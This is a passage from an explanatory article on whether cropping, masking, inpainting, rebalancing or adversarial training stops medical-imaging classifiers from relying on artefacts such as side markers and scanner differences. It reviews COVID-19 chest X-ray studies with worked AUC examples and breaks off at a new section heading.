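# Does cropping or masking known artefacts stop shortcut learning in medical imaging?

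## How a model comes to rely on an artefact, and how a repair is tested

Shortcut learning occurs when a model gives the right answers by relying on a feature that merely accompanies them in its training data. The model fails where that feature is missing or means something else. In medical imaging, such features include pen marks beside skin lesions, the position of the patient in COVID-19 X-rays, and the drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*). A model that relies on them can score well in development and then miss disease in the clinic. The usual repair is to crop out, cover or paint over the known feature, or to choose training images so that it no longer correlates with the diagnosis. Knowing how the model came to use the feature helps in judging whether a repair has worked.

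### One marker, two hospitals

Suppose a team wants a model that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays. It collects 1,000 images of patients with pneumonia from hospital A and 1,000 images of patients without it from hospital B. Technicians at hospital A place a small metal letter in the corner, so a white "R" appears on every image. Hospital B uses no letter. The "R" marks the patient's right side and has nothing to do with the lungs. In this collection, though, it perfectly separates images with pneumonia from those without it, and it is much easier to detect than the faint, variable clouding of an infected lung.

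During training, the model assigns each X-ray a probability of pneumonia. The model is usually a convolutional neural network, which builds its answer up from small local patterns in the image. A loss function measures how far the probability is from the label, which is 1 for disease and 0 for none, and an optimiser repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's parameters to reduce the loss. With cross-entropy, the most common loss, the correction at the output is as large as the gap between probability and label. If an image from hospital A scores 0.5, the gap is 0.5, and any adjustment that raises the probability when the letter is present shrinks it. Once every image with the letter scores 0.99 and every image without it scores 0.01, the gap is 0.01 for every image, so further corrections are small and do little to teach the model what pneumonia looks like.

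This procedure does not distinguish signs of disease from signs of the hospital. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general point that this kind of training selects any feature that suffices to tell the classes apart on the data at hand, and that both cross-entropy and the standard optimisers favour simple rules. The word "shortcut" was already in use in machine learning, but their article grouped under it a range of failures that researchers had studied under other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. It defines shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, such as real use. Animal psychologists already knew the pattern as unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues recount a case in which rats seemed to tell the colours of a maze's walls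 apart but were smelling the paint.

In work on medical images, "shortcut" usually refers to the feature rather than the rule. It means a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, and that the model uses in place of signs of disease. Three related terms are easily confused with it. The letter "R" is an artefact, something visible in the image that belongs to neither the anatomy nor the disease. The hospital is a confounder, a variable linked to both the image's appearance and the label. The link between the letter and pneumonia is a spurious correlation, because it comes from the way the team gathered its images. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that a spurious correlation can exist in the data without the model using it. The letter becomes a shortcut only when the model's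 predictions depend on it.

Confounders can be more specific than which hospital an X-ray came from. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* suggests two that a COVID-19 dataset might contain: very ill patients lie down for X-rays that others take standing, and a ward that admits only COVID-19 patients may have its own machine with a recognisable signature. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar confounder within one hospital, where the inpatient wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers and had different proportions of patients with pneumonia.

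### Why an internal test misses the fault

The team in the example would normally set aside some of its 2,000 images at random, train the model on the rest, and score it on the images set aside. This is an internal test, because the held-out images come from the same sources as the training images. It can detect overfitting, in which a model has in effect memorised its training images and does badly on new ones, but it cannot detect the shortcut, because the held-out images from hospital A carry the letter too. Zech and colleagues stress that a model can do well on images it has never processed and still do badly at another hospital.

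Geirhos and colleagues show why with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the moons are also smaller. A network can therefore sort them by shape, by counting white pixels or by location. All three rules succeed on held-out pictures from the same generator, so the score can't be used to tell which one the network has learned. Only pictures with the stars and moons moved or resized can separate the rules. Adding more pictures of the original kind would not help, nor would adding more X-rays from hospitals A and B.

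The external test therefore uses images from hospitals or collections that contributed nothing to training. If hospital C puts an "R" on all its X-rays, or on none, a model that responds only to the letter will give every patient there the same answer. Developers have often skipped this test. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* attributes the neglect of poor generalisation to the habit of drawing test images from the same population as the training images.

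The usual score in both kinds of test is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if three patients with pneumonia score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two patients without it score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Perfect ranking gives 1.0, while random scores, or the same score for everybody, give 0.5, the level of chance. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no cut-off above which a patient counts as ill. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues chose it for that reason in *Mask of truth* (2024).

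An AUC computed on pooled data from several hospitals can be badly misleading, as a less extreme version of the example shows. Suppose hospital A supplies 900 of the 1,000 positives and 100 of the 1,000 negatives, and hospital B supplies the rest. A model that responds only to the letter ranks every image from A above every image from B. In 81% of positive–negative pairs, the positive comes from A and the negative from B, so the model ranks them correctly. In 1%, the reverse is true and the model ranks them wrongly. The other 18% of pairs come from within one hospital and are ties, which count as half correct. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.90, although the model responds to nothing in the lungs. Within either hospital alone, the AUC would be 0.5.

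The radiographs that Zech and colleagues assembled had this kind of imbalance. In that collection, 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The metal tokens marking left and right also often appeared in ways specific to one site.

### Four repairs, and what each requires

Cropping keeps a rectangle of the image and discards the rest. To crop an X-ray to the chest, a team has to know where the region of interest is, meaning the part of the image where a clinician looks for the disease. The artefact also has to be outside the rectangle. The team doesn't need a list of artefacts, because cropping removes a letter in the corner along with anything else outside the rectangle, even if nobody had noticed it.

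Masking keeps the image at its full size and replaces chosen pixels with a constant:

`x' = m*x + (1-m)*c`

Here x is the original image as a grid of brightness values, x' is the repaired image, and c is the fill value, usually 0 for black. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with a 1 for each pixel to keep and a 0 for each pixel to replace. The formula applies to each pixel separately. A pixel inside the white letter, with brightness 230 and m = 0, becomes 0 × 230 + 1 × 0 = 0. A lung pixel with brightness 90 and m = 1 stays at 90.

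The effect of masking depends on which pixels are set to zero. A team can zero out the artefact, which requires knowing its position in each image, or everything except the organ, which requires an outline of the organ. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so researchers often take them from a segmentation model, a network that labels each pixel as organ or background. Sourget and colleagues obtained their lung outlines this way and dropped the images whose outlines did poorly on an automated quality check. They still found an inaccurate one, with part of the mask outside the chest.

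Masking can also replace the old artefact with a new one. If the team blacks out the corner only in images that have a letter there, the black corner correlates with pneumonia just as the letter did. The team can avoid this by blacking out the same corner in every image from both hospitals. A mask that follows the edge of an organ has a related weakness, because it hides the organ's contents but leaves its size and shape visible.

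Inpainting replaces the chosen pixels with generated content that resembles the surroundings, so c in the formula becomes an image instead of a constant. A team still has to know where the artefact is, and it needs a generator that doesn't erase or invent signs of disease. Generated texture may also differ subtly from real texture. If only one hospital's images are inpainted, the model could use that difference as a shortcut, and it would be harder to spot than a black patch.

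Without altering any pixels, rebalancing changes which images the model learns from, or how much each one counts, until the confounder no longer predicts the label. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) group images by diagnosis and confounder, then draw repeatedly from the smaller groups. In the collection with 900 and 100 images, that would mean using each of the 100 pneumonia images from hospital B and the 100 healthy images from hospital A about nine times. The letter would then occur equally often with and without pneumonia. Repetition could not balance the original collection, because hospital B supplied no pneumonia images to repeat.

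Rebalancing requires a record of which images contain the confounder, though not of where in the image it sits. Often no such record exists. To study chest drains, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students search X-rays by hand until they had found 300 collapsed lungs with a drain in place. Doing this for every possible confounder is infeasible, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds that hospitals record metadata too inconsistently for developers to keep track of them all. Networks can also exploit traces in an image that people do not perceive, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025), so people cannot list these cues or mask them by eye.

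### Three tests of a repair

A rise in external performance is the evidence closest to what a clinic needs. To test for it, researchers train one model on the original images and another on the repaired ones, then score both on the same patients from a new hospital, repairing the test images for the second model too. A narrower gap between internal and external scores is weaker evidence, because removing a shortcut lowers the internal score, which shrinks the gap even if the model does no better at the new hospital.

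Cropping can raise a model's score at a new hospital for reasons other than the loss of a shortcut. Networks often work on images reduced to a small size (224 by 224 pixels in Zech and colleagues' study), so cropping to the chest devotes more pixels to the lungs, which may itself improve the score. The absence of a rise is also ambiguous, because the new hospital may have sicker patients or label images by different criteria. Zech and colleagues note that such differences can push an external score above the internal one as well as below it. Their own external collection contained 39 images with pneumonia, which left wide margins of error around every AUC they computed on it. Phuntsho and colleagues also observe that a fall in performance at another hospital does not identify the cue behind it.

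A good score on external data also doesn't show that a model is free of shortcuts. Some confounders are found in most hospitals, because doctors routinely drain collapsed lungs and use portable scanners for patients too ill to travel. Zech and colleagues warn that a model exploiting such common practices may generalise well but have little clinical use. The patient who needs the diagnosis is the one in the emergency department with an untreated collapsed lung, who has no drain yet. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues likewise cite earlier work on COVID-19, which concluded that external data alone cannot establish that a model is reliable.

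Another way to test a repair is to train a separate classifier on the repaired images to predict their source (the hospital, scanner or dataset they came from) instead of the diagnosis. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the same method for detecting differences between any two datasets. If hospital A supplied all the pneumonia images and hospital B none, the classifier could identify the hospital by recognising pneumonia, and its success would prove nothing about artefacts. Restricting the test to healthy lungs from both hospitals prevents this. However, one hospital's patients may still be older or heavier than the other's, so the classifier could identify the hospital from real anatomy, which no mask should remove.

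If the classifier succeeds under these conditions, information about the source has survived the repair. If it fails, the result holds only for that classifier and that number of images, and a larger network might still succeed. Success doesn't show that the diagnostic model uses the information, and Phuntsho and colleagues distinguish between encoding a cue and relying on it. To demonstrate reliance, an experimenter has to change the cue while keeping the clinical content fixed, for instance by scanning the same tissue specimen on two machines, and check whether the prediction changes.

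The remaining test blanks out only the region of interest. Without the lungs, a model should have an AUC of about 0.5 for a lung disease, so a clearly higher AUC means that the rest of the image carries information about the label. Geirhos and colleagues recommend baselines of this type, which check whether a model does suspiciously well without the features it is supposed to need. The test has two versions, and Sourget and colleagues ran both. Retraining a model on blanked images shows whether those images still contain information about the label. Feeding blanked images to a model trained on complete ones comes closer to showing what that model depends on, but large black areas are unlike anything in its training and may distort its output for that reason alone.

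The information left after masking may include real signs of disease. An enlarged heart lies largely between the lungs, so removing only the lungs leaves the main sign of that condition visible, and fluid around the lungs collects in a space that can extend beyond their outline. Sourget and colleagues therefore compared a mask that followed the outline of the lungs with one that removed a whole box around them, which also hid their shape. They asked a radiology resident to read the same masked images, reasoning that a signal a trained reader cannot use is unlikely to be a recognised sign of disease. They also fitted a simple model to the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, since a score above 0.5 may only reflect that older people are ill more often. Even with these controls, they regard the method as a way to gauge the risk of shortcuts, and they leave it to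 further analysis to prove whether a shortcut is present.

The blanking test is more useful for some repairs than for others. After masking a ruler or a text marker, a team can blank the lesion or the lungs in the repaired images and check whether anything predictive remains. If the repair keeps only the lungs, blanking them leaves a black image with at most a silhouette, so the test is useful only before the repair, to estimate how much it will discard. In both cases, an AUC of 0.5 does not rule out spurious features inside the region of interest, because blanking the region removes them too. For example, a chest drain often runs across the lung and disappears with it.

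## COVID-19 chest X-rays with everything but the lungs removed

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained X-ray classifiers on collections much like the one from hospitals A and B. Few hospitals had released large sets of X-rays from patients with and without the disease, so researchers combined public repositories, taking positives from some and negatives from others. COVID-19 pneumonia appears in the lungs, while the most obvious differences between repositories, such as letters and arrows, are mostly outside them. Several teams therefore blacked out everything but the lungs and tested whether their models did better on X-rays from sources not used in training.

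### One source for the sick, another for the healthy

A widely used collection called COVIDx shows how closely source and diagnosis could coincide. Its makers assembled it to train a network named COVID-Net. Trivedi, Robinson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning models for COVID-19 chest x-ray classification*, counted its images by source and diagnosis, keeping one image per patient:

| Source | Healthy | Other pneumonia | COVID-19 |
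|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA | 8,851 | 6,012 | 0 |
| covid-chestxray | 0 | 28 | 289 |
| ActualMed | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| SIRM | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| Figure 1 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The RSNA dataset, which came from a pneumonia-detection competition, supplied every healthy patient and nearly every patient with another kind of pneumonia, but nobody with COVID-19. A model that could only tell RSNA images from the rest would rank all 421 COVID-19 images above 14,863 of the 14,891 other images and tie them with the remaining 28, giving it an AUC of 0.999 for COVID-19.

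DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, call this arrangement near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the sources then predicts the diagnosis. In their preprint (the journal version followed in 2021), they built two datasets to measure its effect. Dataset I was built the usual way, with positives from covid-chestxray, a collection of X-rays from journal figures and websites that then held 408 usable images, and 112,120 negatives from a US National Institutes of Health repository. They intended Dataset II to be a fairer case. All its images came from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positives from several hospitals and 96,270 negatives from one.

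DeGrave and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network often used for chest X-rays, on each dataset separately. The model trained on one dataset, probably Dataset I, had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.76 on the other. The model trained on the other dataset had AUCs of 0.995 and 0.70. I matched the first result to Dataset I because the researchers report that the model trained there lost half its performance, and 0.992 to 0.76 is a fall from 0.49 to 0.26 above chance. The Valencian data did not prevent the problem, although the researchers had expected them to contain fewer spurious correlations. The two Valencian repositories still came from different sets of hospitals and different periods.

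A low external score can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler models had just as large a gap, which counts against the idea that the network's flexibility caused it. The labels also differed between the datasets. Journal figures probably show the disease clearly, whereas the Valencian images were labelled positive from laboratory tests, and some of those patients may have had no signs visible on an X-ray. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Valencian image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

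### Moving a letter and a pair of shoulders

To find out what the models relied on, DeGrave and colleagues drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted side markers, arrows, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. The researchers then edited images by hand to check whether these features influenced the predictions.

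In one test, the researchers swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's output is in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease, so 0 means 50%. With the positive image's marker, the negative image's score rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to almost exactly 50%. The positive image's score fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still corresponds to a probability of about 99%. For comparison, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

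Shoulder position had a similar effect. The shoulders tended to touch the top border in positive images and sat slightly lower in negative ones. Moving the shoulders and collarbones of one negative X-ray into the top corners raised the model's log odds of COVID-19 from −11.24 to −4.77, or from odds of about 1 in 76,000 to 1 in 120. The model would still have classified that patient as negative. These edits show that the model relied on the cues, but the effect sizes are for individual images, not averages.

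The models had probably learned something about the disease too. DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into images resembling the positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, as real pneumonia would, but it also added or removed markers and altered the brightness of the borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class. Because the network changed all these features together, this test can't separate the contribution of the lungs from that of the borders.

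### Shortcuts that pass an external test

Like the chest drains described earlier, a patient's sex could serve as a shortcut that still works at a new hospital. Suppose the proportion of men is higher among COVID-19 patients than among other patients, both in the training data and at the new hospital. A model that recognises a patient's sex from the X-ray and uses it to predict COVID-19 will then score above chance at the new hospital without recognising the disease. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether networks could recognise such attributes by training them to predict sex and projection (whether the beam crossed the chest from front to back or from back to front). The AUCs ranged from 0.949 to 0.999 across internal and external tests, so the networks recognised both attributes nearly as well at new hospitals as at the ones that supplied the training data.

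For such a shortcut to work, a model must recognise the attribute, and the attribute must be associated with the disease in the same direction in both datasets. Projection does not meet the second condition here. In Dataset II, 58.1% of the images in the positive repository were front-to-back views, against 4.7% in the negative one. In Dataset I the shares were 26% and 40%, so learning from the Valencian data to treat a front-to-back view as a sign of COVID-19 would have lowered a model's score on the external test. Shoulder position is a better candidate, since DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in both datasets.

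They conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their models' performance. Half of that performance disappeared in the external test, and part of the rest may have come from shortcuts that also work at the test hospital. This second point is plausible, but nobody measured how much of the external 0.70 or 0.76 came from positioning. It also complicates the trials of masking. If a mask removes such a shortcut, the external score can fall even though the model has improved.

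### Masks and external scores

According to Trivedi and colleagues, a 2020 study by Tartaglione and colleagues proposed two repairs for collections of this kind: masking everything outside the lungs, and histogram equalisation, which evens out differences in contrast between images. Equalisation replaces each pixel's brightness with its rank within the image, so a pixel brighter than half the others becomes mid-grey, whatever its original value. X-rays from machines that produce dark images and machines that produce pale ones then use the same range of greys in similar proportions.

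Trivedi and colleagues tested masking and equalisation together. They trained classifiers on COVIDx to separate healthy lungs, other pneumonia and COVID-19, then tested them on 31,530 X-rays from a Chinese consortium of hospitals. They used three existing networks as feature extractors, which turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and trained a small classifier on the numbers from each network. One network had been trained on chest X-rays, another on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs), and the third was COVID-Net itself. Each cell in the table gives the AUC before and after the two steps. The disease AUC is averaged over the three classes, each compared with the other two. The source columns come from separate classifiers that predicted which dataset an image came from.

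| Feature extractor | Disease, internal | Disease, external | Source, all COVIDx images | Source, COVID-19 images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.97 → 0.92 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| ImageNet | 0.96 → 0.94 | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.97 → 0.91 |
| COVID-Net | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.59 → 0.63 | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.85 |

The external score rose every time but remained low. For the extractor with the largest gain, accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 0.34 to 0.42, where guessing gives 0.33. Trivedi and colleagues report margins of 0.02 or 0.03 on each external AUC, which describe how much the score varied when they retrained the classifier. These margins don't account for every version being tested on the same external collection.

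The last column of the table is the most informative about the mask because all the patients in it have COVID-19. The classifiers can't have succeeded by recognising who was ill, yet they reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.91 after the repair. Differences in severity or age could explain part of this. A much cruder classifier, given only the number of pixels at each brightness, still reached 0.75.

Trivedi and colleagues never applied the two steps separately, so we can't tell from their results what the mask contributed. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) come closer in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, because they equalised every image and then compared models trained with and without a lung mask. They used a later version of COVIDx and a Valencian databank, BIMCV, which supplied both positives and negatives. Patients counted as positive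 or negative only if they had a laboratory test from the same day as the X-ray.

Before masking anything, the researchers trained four networks on COVIDx positives and BIMCV negatives, then tested them on BIMCV positives and COVIDx negatives. The networks detected between 84% and 94% of the COVID-19 cases in held-out images from the training combination, but only between 4% and 8% when the sources were exchanged. That is worse than chance, so the networks were evidently sorting images by origin. The reversal was less complete for networks trained on the second combination and tested on the first. They detected between 42% and 80% of the cases, but most of the images they called positive were false alarms.

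Dhont and colleagues then set all pixels outside the lungs to zero and concluded that performance did not change. Their numbers allow a slightly more favourable reading. For networks trained on COVIDx and tested on BIMCV, the share of COVID-19 cases detected moved as follows:

| Network | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| ResNet50 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
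| DenseNet201 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

Precision, the share of positive calls that were correct, rose slightly for all four networks, so the two large gains did not come merely from calling more patients positive. Because the test set held 300 images of each class, accuracy can be worked out from the two rates, and its average rose from about 57% to 61%. With training on BIMCV and testing on COVIDx, average accuracy rose from about 63% to 68%. Differences of this size between single training runs tested on 600 images could partly be luck. Dhont and colleagues are still right on the larger point, because the masked networks had a precision of at least 0.95 on images from COVIDx itself, far above their precision on BIMCV.

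### A small gain and a doubtful external test

Bassi and Attux (2022) report the most favourable result for masking in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*. They joined a segmentation network to a DenseNet201 classifier to remove almost everything but the lungs from its input, and compared this with a DenseNet201 that received the whole X-ray. Both learned to distinguish healthy lungs, pneumonia and COVID-19. On external images, the AUC was 0.917 with segmentation and 0.906 without.

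The external test held only 150 images, 50 from each class. The segmented model classified 118 correctly and the model without segmentation 111. Bassi and Attux used a Bayesian calculation to estimate the probable range of the true accuracy, which was 69.5% to 82.6% with segmentation and 64.6% to 78.6% without. These ranges mostly overlap. The segmented model classified eight more pneumonia cases and four more COVID-19 cases correctly, but five fewer healthy ones. It also had an extra normalisation step intended to help it generalise, so even this small difference can't be attributed to the mask alone.

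The external test had a more basic weakness, which was that all its COVID-19 images came from a medical school in Hannover and all its healthy and pneumonia images came from Stanford. Source therefore matched label in the test, as it had in training. Nobody knows whether Hannover's images differ from Stanford's in the way that the training sources differed from each other, so it is unclear whether a shortcut learned in training would help on the test. Bassi and Attux had a good reason to take the COVID-19 images from a single distant hospital, since public COVID-19 collections often share images and this choice made overlap with the training data unlikely. However, they had also used other images from the same external sources to decide when to stop training. An AUC above 0.9 under these conditions is weak evidence that a model would separate COVID-19 patients from others within one hospital.

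Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, compared models given whole chest X-rays with models given only the lungs, using 2,678 images from eight sources. On an internal test, the best F1 for COVID-19, a score out of 1 that combines precision and the share of cases detected, dropped from 0.94 with whole images to 0.83 with lungs only. Heatmaps showed that the whole-image models concentrated heavily on the upper corners, where X-rays often carry printed notes. One such note, "AP Portable", identifies a mobile machine, which staff use for patients who can't stand. The lower score could come from losing cues like this or from losing detail needed for diagnosis, and an internal test can't show which.

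Teixeira and colleagues also trained networks to identify the source of an image. The average F1 for the two main sources fell from 0.93 to 0.78 after segmentation, but for RSNA alone it was still 0.91. In a cross-dataset test, they trained on COVID-19 images from one group of sources and tested on COVID-19 images from another. The AUC reached 0.9, which they took as evidence that the model was identifying COVID-19 and not the source. But RSNA supplied negatives to both training and test sets, as they acknowledge, so a model could have scored just as well by recognising RSNA images, which were still identifiable after segmentation. They ran this test only on segmented images, so the mask's effect on the result is unknown.

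### What is left inside the outline

Since markers and borders were gone, the surviving information about the source must lie in the lungs or in the outline of the mask. Dhont and colleagues attribute it to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation with classifiers that each test for one property of an image. Both sharpness and contrast separated positives from negatives in COVIDx, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals, including BIMCV. Masking along the edge of the lungs does not remove differences in sharpness, which can reflect the scanner, the file format or the number of times somebody has resized an image. A photograph of a journal page differs from a hospital's original file in all three.

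If a team applies equalisation before the mask, it can carry information from the background into the lungs. For example, a lung pixel might be brighter than 30% of the pixels in an X-ray. If the same X-ray had a black border making up a fifth of the picture, that pixel would be brighter than 44% of the pixels, and equalisation would turn it a lighter grey than it would without the border. Masking afterwards would remove the border but leave the lung lighter.

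Disease can change the outline that a segmentation network draws around the lungs. *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) cites earlier work reporting that these networks sometimes fail on lungs with extensive damage. Dense pneumonia looks white on an X-ray, like the tissue around the lungs, so a network may leave the diseased part outside the mask. The classifier then loses the region it needs. It may also gain a new cue, the odd shape of the masked lung, but this would work only as long as the same segmentation network made the same mistakes.

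### Training a model against its source

Trivedi and colleagues compared the mask with a method they call feature disentanglement, which changes the model's internal representation of the image rather than its pixels. The method uses a technique from a 2015 paper by Ganin and Lempitsky and aims to produce a representation from which a classifier can predict the disease but not the image's source.

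One of the three feature extractors first turns an X-ray into a list of 1,024 or 2,048 numbers. The extractor stays fixed throughout. A small trainable network, the encoder, compresses the list to 64 numbers, which then go to two classifiers. One predicts the disease and the other predicts which dataset the image came from. Training adjusts the encoder and the disease classifier to make this quantity as small as possible:

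`E = L_disease - λ * L_source`

Each L is the loss of one classifier, and λ sets how much the source loss counts. Training also adjusts the source classifier to reduce its own loss. The two objectives conflict, so the technique is called adversarial. The source classifier gets better at finding traces of the dataset, while the encoder changes its 64 numbers to remove them. A "gradient reversal layer" between the two flips the sign of the correction that the source classifier passes back, so the correction makes the source harder to predict instead of easier.

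Suppose λ is 1 and both the disease and the source can be predicted well from the 64 numbers, with an average loss of 0.1 for each. Because of the minus sign, the two losses cancel and E is 0. Now suppose the encoder hides the source so well that the classifier can only guess evenly among the five datasets, which raises its loss to about 1.6. Even if the disease also becomes harder to predict and its loss rises to 0.4, E falls to −1.2. Training lowers E, so it favours the second description despite some loss of accuracy on the training data. Trivedi and colleagues started λ at 10 and lowered it to 1 over up to 200 passes through the data, so that training focused first on hiding the source and later gave more weight to the diagnosis. After each pass, they also trained the source classifier until it stopped improving, which made the results vary less from run to run.

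Adversarial training did better than masking on the Chinese X-rays for all three extractors. Without masking, it raised the external AUC from 0.55 to 0.68 for the chest X-ray extractor, from 0.64 to 0.73 for ImageNet and from 0.59 to 0.67 for COVID-Net. The internal AUC fell to between 0.85 and 0.92. Adding masking and equalisation had no consistent effect. The external AUC rose to 0.71 for the chest X-ray extractor, stayed at 0.73 for ImageNet and dropped to 0.62 for COVID-Net, slightly below the 0.63 it achieved with masking and equalisation alone. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the two preprocessing steps discard signs of disease. COVID-Net was also originally trained on unmasked images, so it may have produced poor features from masked ones.

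After adversarial training, the source classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on unmasked images, close to chance. The encoder probably removed less information about the source than these scores suggest. With the chest X-ray extractor, the internal AUC for disease averaged 0.90 over three classes, so the AUC for COVID-19 must have been at least 0.70, even if the model separated the other two classes perfectly. In COVIDx, a score that ranks COVID-19 images above the others also ranks the four smaller sources above RSNA. The 64 numbers must therefore have been enough to separate RSNA from the other sources with an AUC of about 0.70, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.56 over the five sources. Some information about the source apparently survived in a form that the source classifier failed to use.

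DeGrave and colleagues had already raised a more fundamental objection to methods of this type. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, predicting the source is the same task as predicting the disease. The two losses are then equal, and E becomes (1 − λ) × L. When λ is above 1, training can lower E only by making the disease harder to recognise, and when λ is 1 the terms cancel and the encoder learns nothing. The method therefore needs some images whose diagnosis is not the usual one for their source.

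COVIDx avoids the extreme case because RSNA contains both healthy people and patients with pneumonia. The encoder can separate those two groups without revealing the source. It can't do the same for COVID-19, because none of the COVID-19 images come from RSNA. In a plot of the encoded images, COVID-19 and other pneumonia became harder to tell apart after adversarial training. The external AUC averages over all three classes, so some of the improvement may have come from separating healthy lungs from diseased ones. A clinic that wanted a COVID-19 detector would need the AUC for COVID-19 alone. Later disentanglement methods also depend on how the sources overlap. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek instead recommend that each institution contribute data from patients with COVID-19 and patients without it.

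### Covering the lungs, and changing what the model learned first

Haynes and colleagues trained on whole images and covered the lungs only in testing, a version of the blanking test that researchers have also applied to other diseases. Their training collection again combined COVID-19 images from covid-chestxray with negatives from Stanford. They placed a black box over the lungs in one copy of the internal test images and, as a control, at a random position in another copy. They also assembled three external collections. The most useful contained 426 positives and 426 negatives from a single hospital in Granada, all from the same period and taken in the same projection, so a model could not improve its score by telling hospitals apart.

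The table gives AUCs, averaged over three training runs, for four of their six models. DarkCovidNet is a network another team designed for COVID-19. The other three are DenseNet-121 networks that differ in their pretraining.

| Model | Internal | Granada | Random box | Lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.510 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
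| DenseNet, chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet, chest X-rays and private COVID-19 data | 0.881 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |

DarkCovidNet separated the internal test images perfectly but performed close to chance on the Granada images. With the lungs covered, it still had an AUC of 0.842. The ImageNet model's AUC fell by only 0.04 when the box moved from a random position to the lungs, so it relied very little on the lungs in these images. The two models pretrained on chest X-rays lost more when the lungs were covered and did much better on the Granada images. The random box distorts the image in a similar way, so comparing the last two columns is more trustworthy than using the last column alone.

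The second and third rows are the cleanest comparison. Both models started with ImageNet and finished with the same COVID-19 training, but in between, the third also learned to tell pneumonia from healthy lungs. That extra stage raised the AUC in Granada by 0.17. It also made the internal score much worse, so a team with no external data would have rejected the better model. The fourth model's earlier training included more than 3,000 private COVID-19 images, so its results don't isolate the effect of learning from chest X-rays.

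Pretraining on chest X-rays doesn't always help. In Trivedi and colleagues' trial, the extractor pretrained on chest X-rays had the worst external score of the three before any repair, 0.55 against 0.64 for ImageNet. Trivedi and colleagues kept their extractors fixed, while Haynes and colleagues continued to train the whole network. The two studies also used different external hospitals. Either difference could explain why the results disagree.

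### How much the mask bought

In Trivedi and colleagues' trial, masking and equalisation together closed about a quarter of the gap between the external AUC and the original internal AUC for one extractor, and about a tenth for the other two. Dhont and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the mask, and they also had an external test with positives and negatives from one databank. Masking raised accuracy on that test by about four percentage points, to about 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Bassi and Attux's two models differed by seven images out of 150. The gains mostly point the same way, so masking probably helped a little, but none of these trials produced a masked model that maintained its internal performance on a sound external test.

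These studies date from the first years of the pandemic and its aftermath, and they used convolutional networks on some of the most confounded datasets in medical imaging. If the sources had overlapped more, masking would have had less to correct, and what it removed might have been a larger share of the problem. The more practical danger for teams at the time was relying on internal scores. After masking, Trivedi and colleagues' models still scored 0.89 to 0.94 on COVIDx, high enough that a team without external data could have concluded that masking had worked.

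## Chest X-rays and eye photographs with the diagnostic region removed

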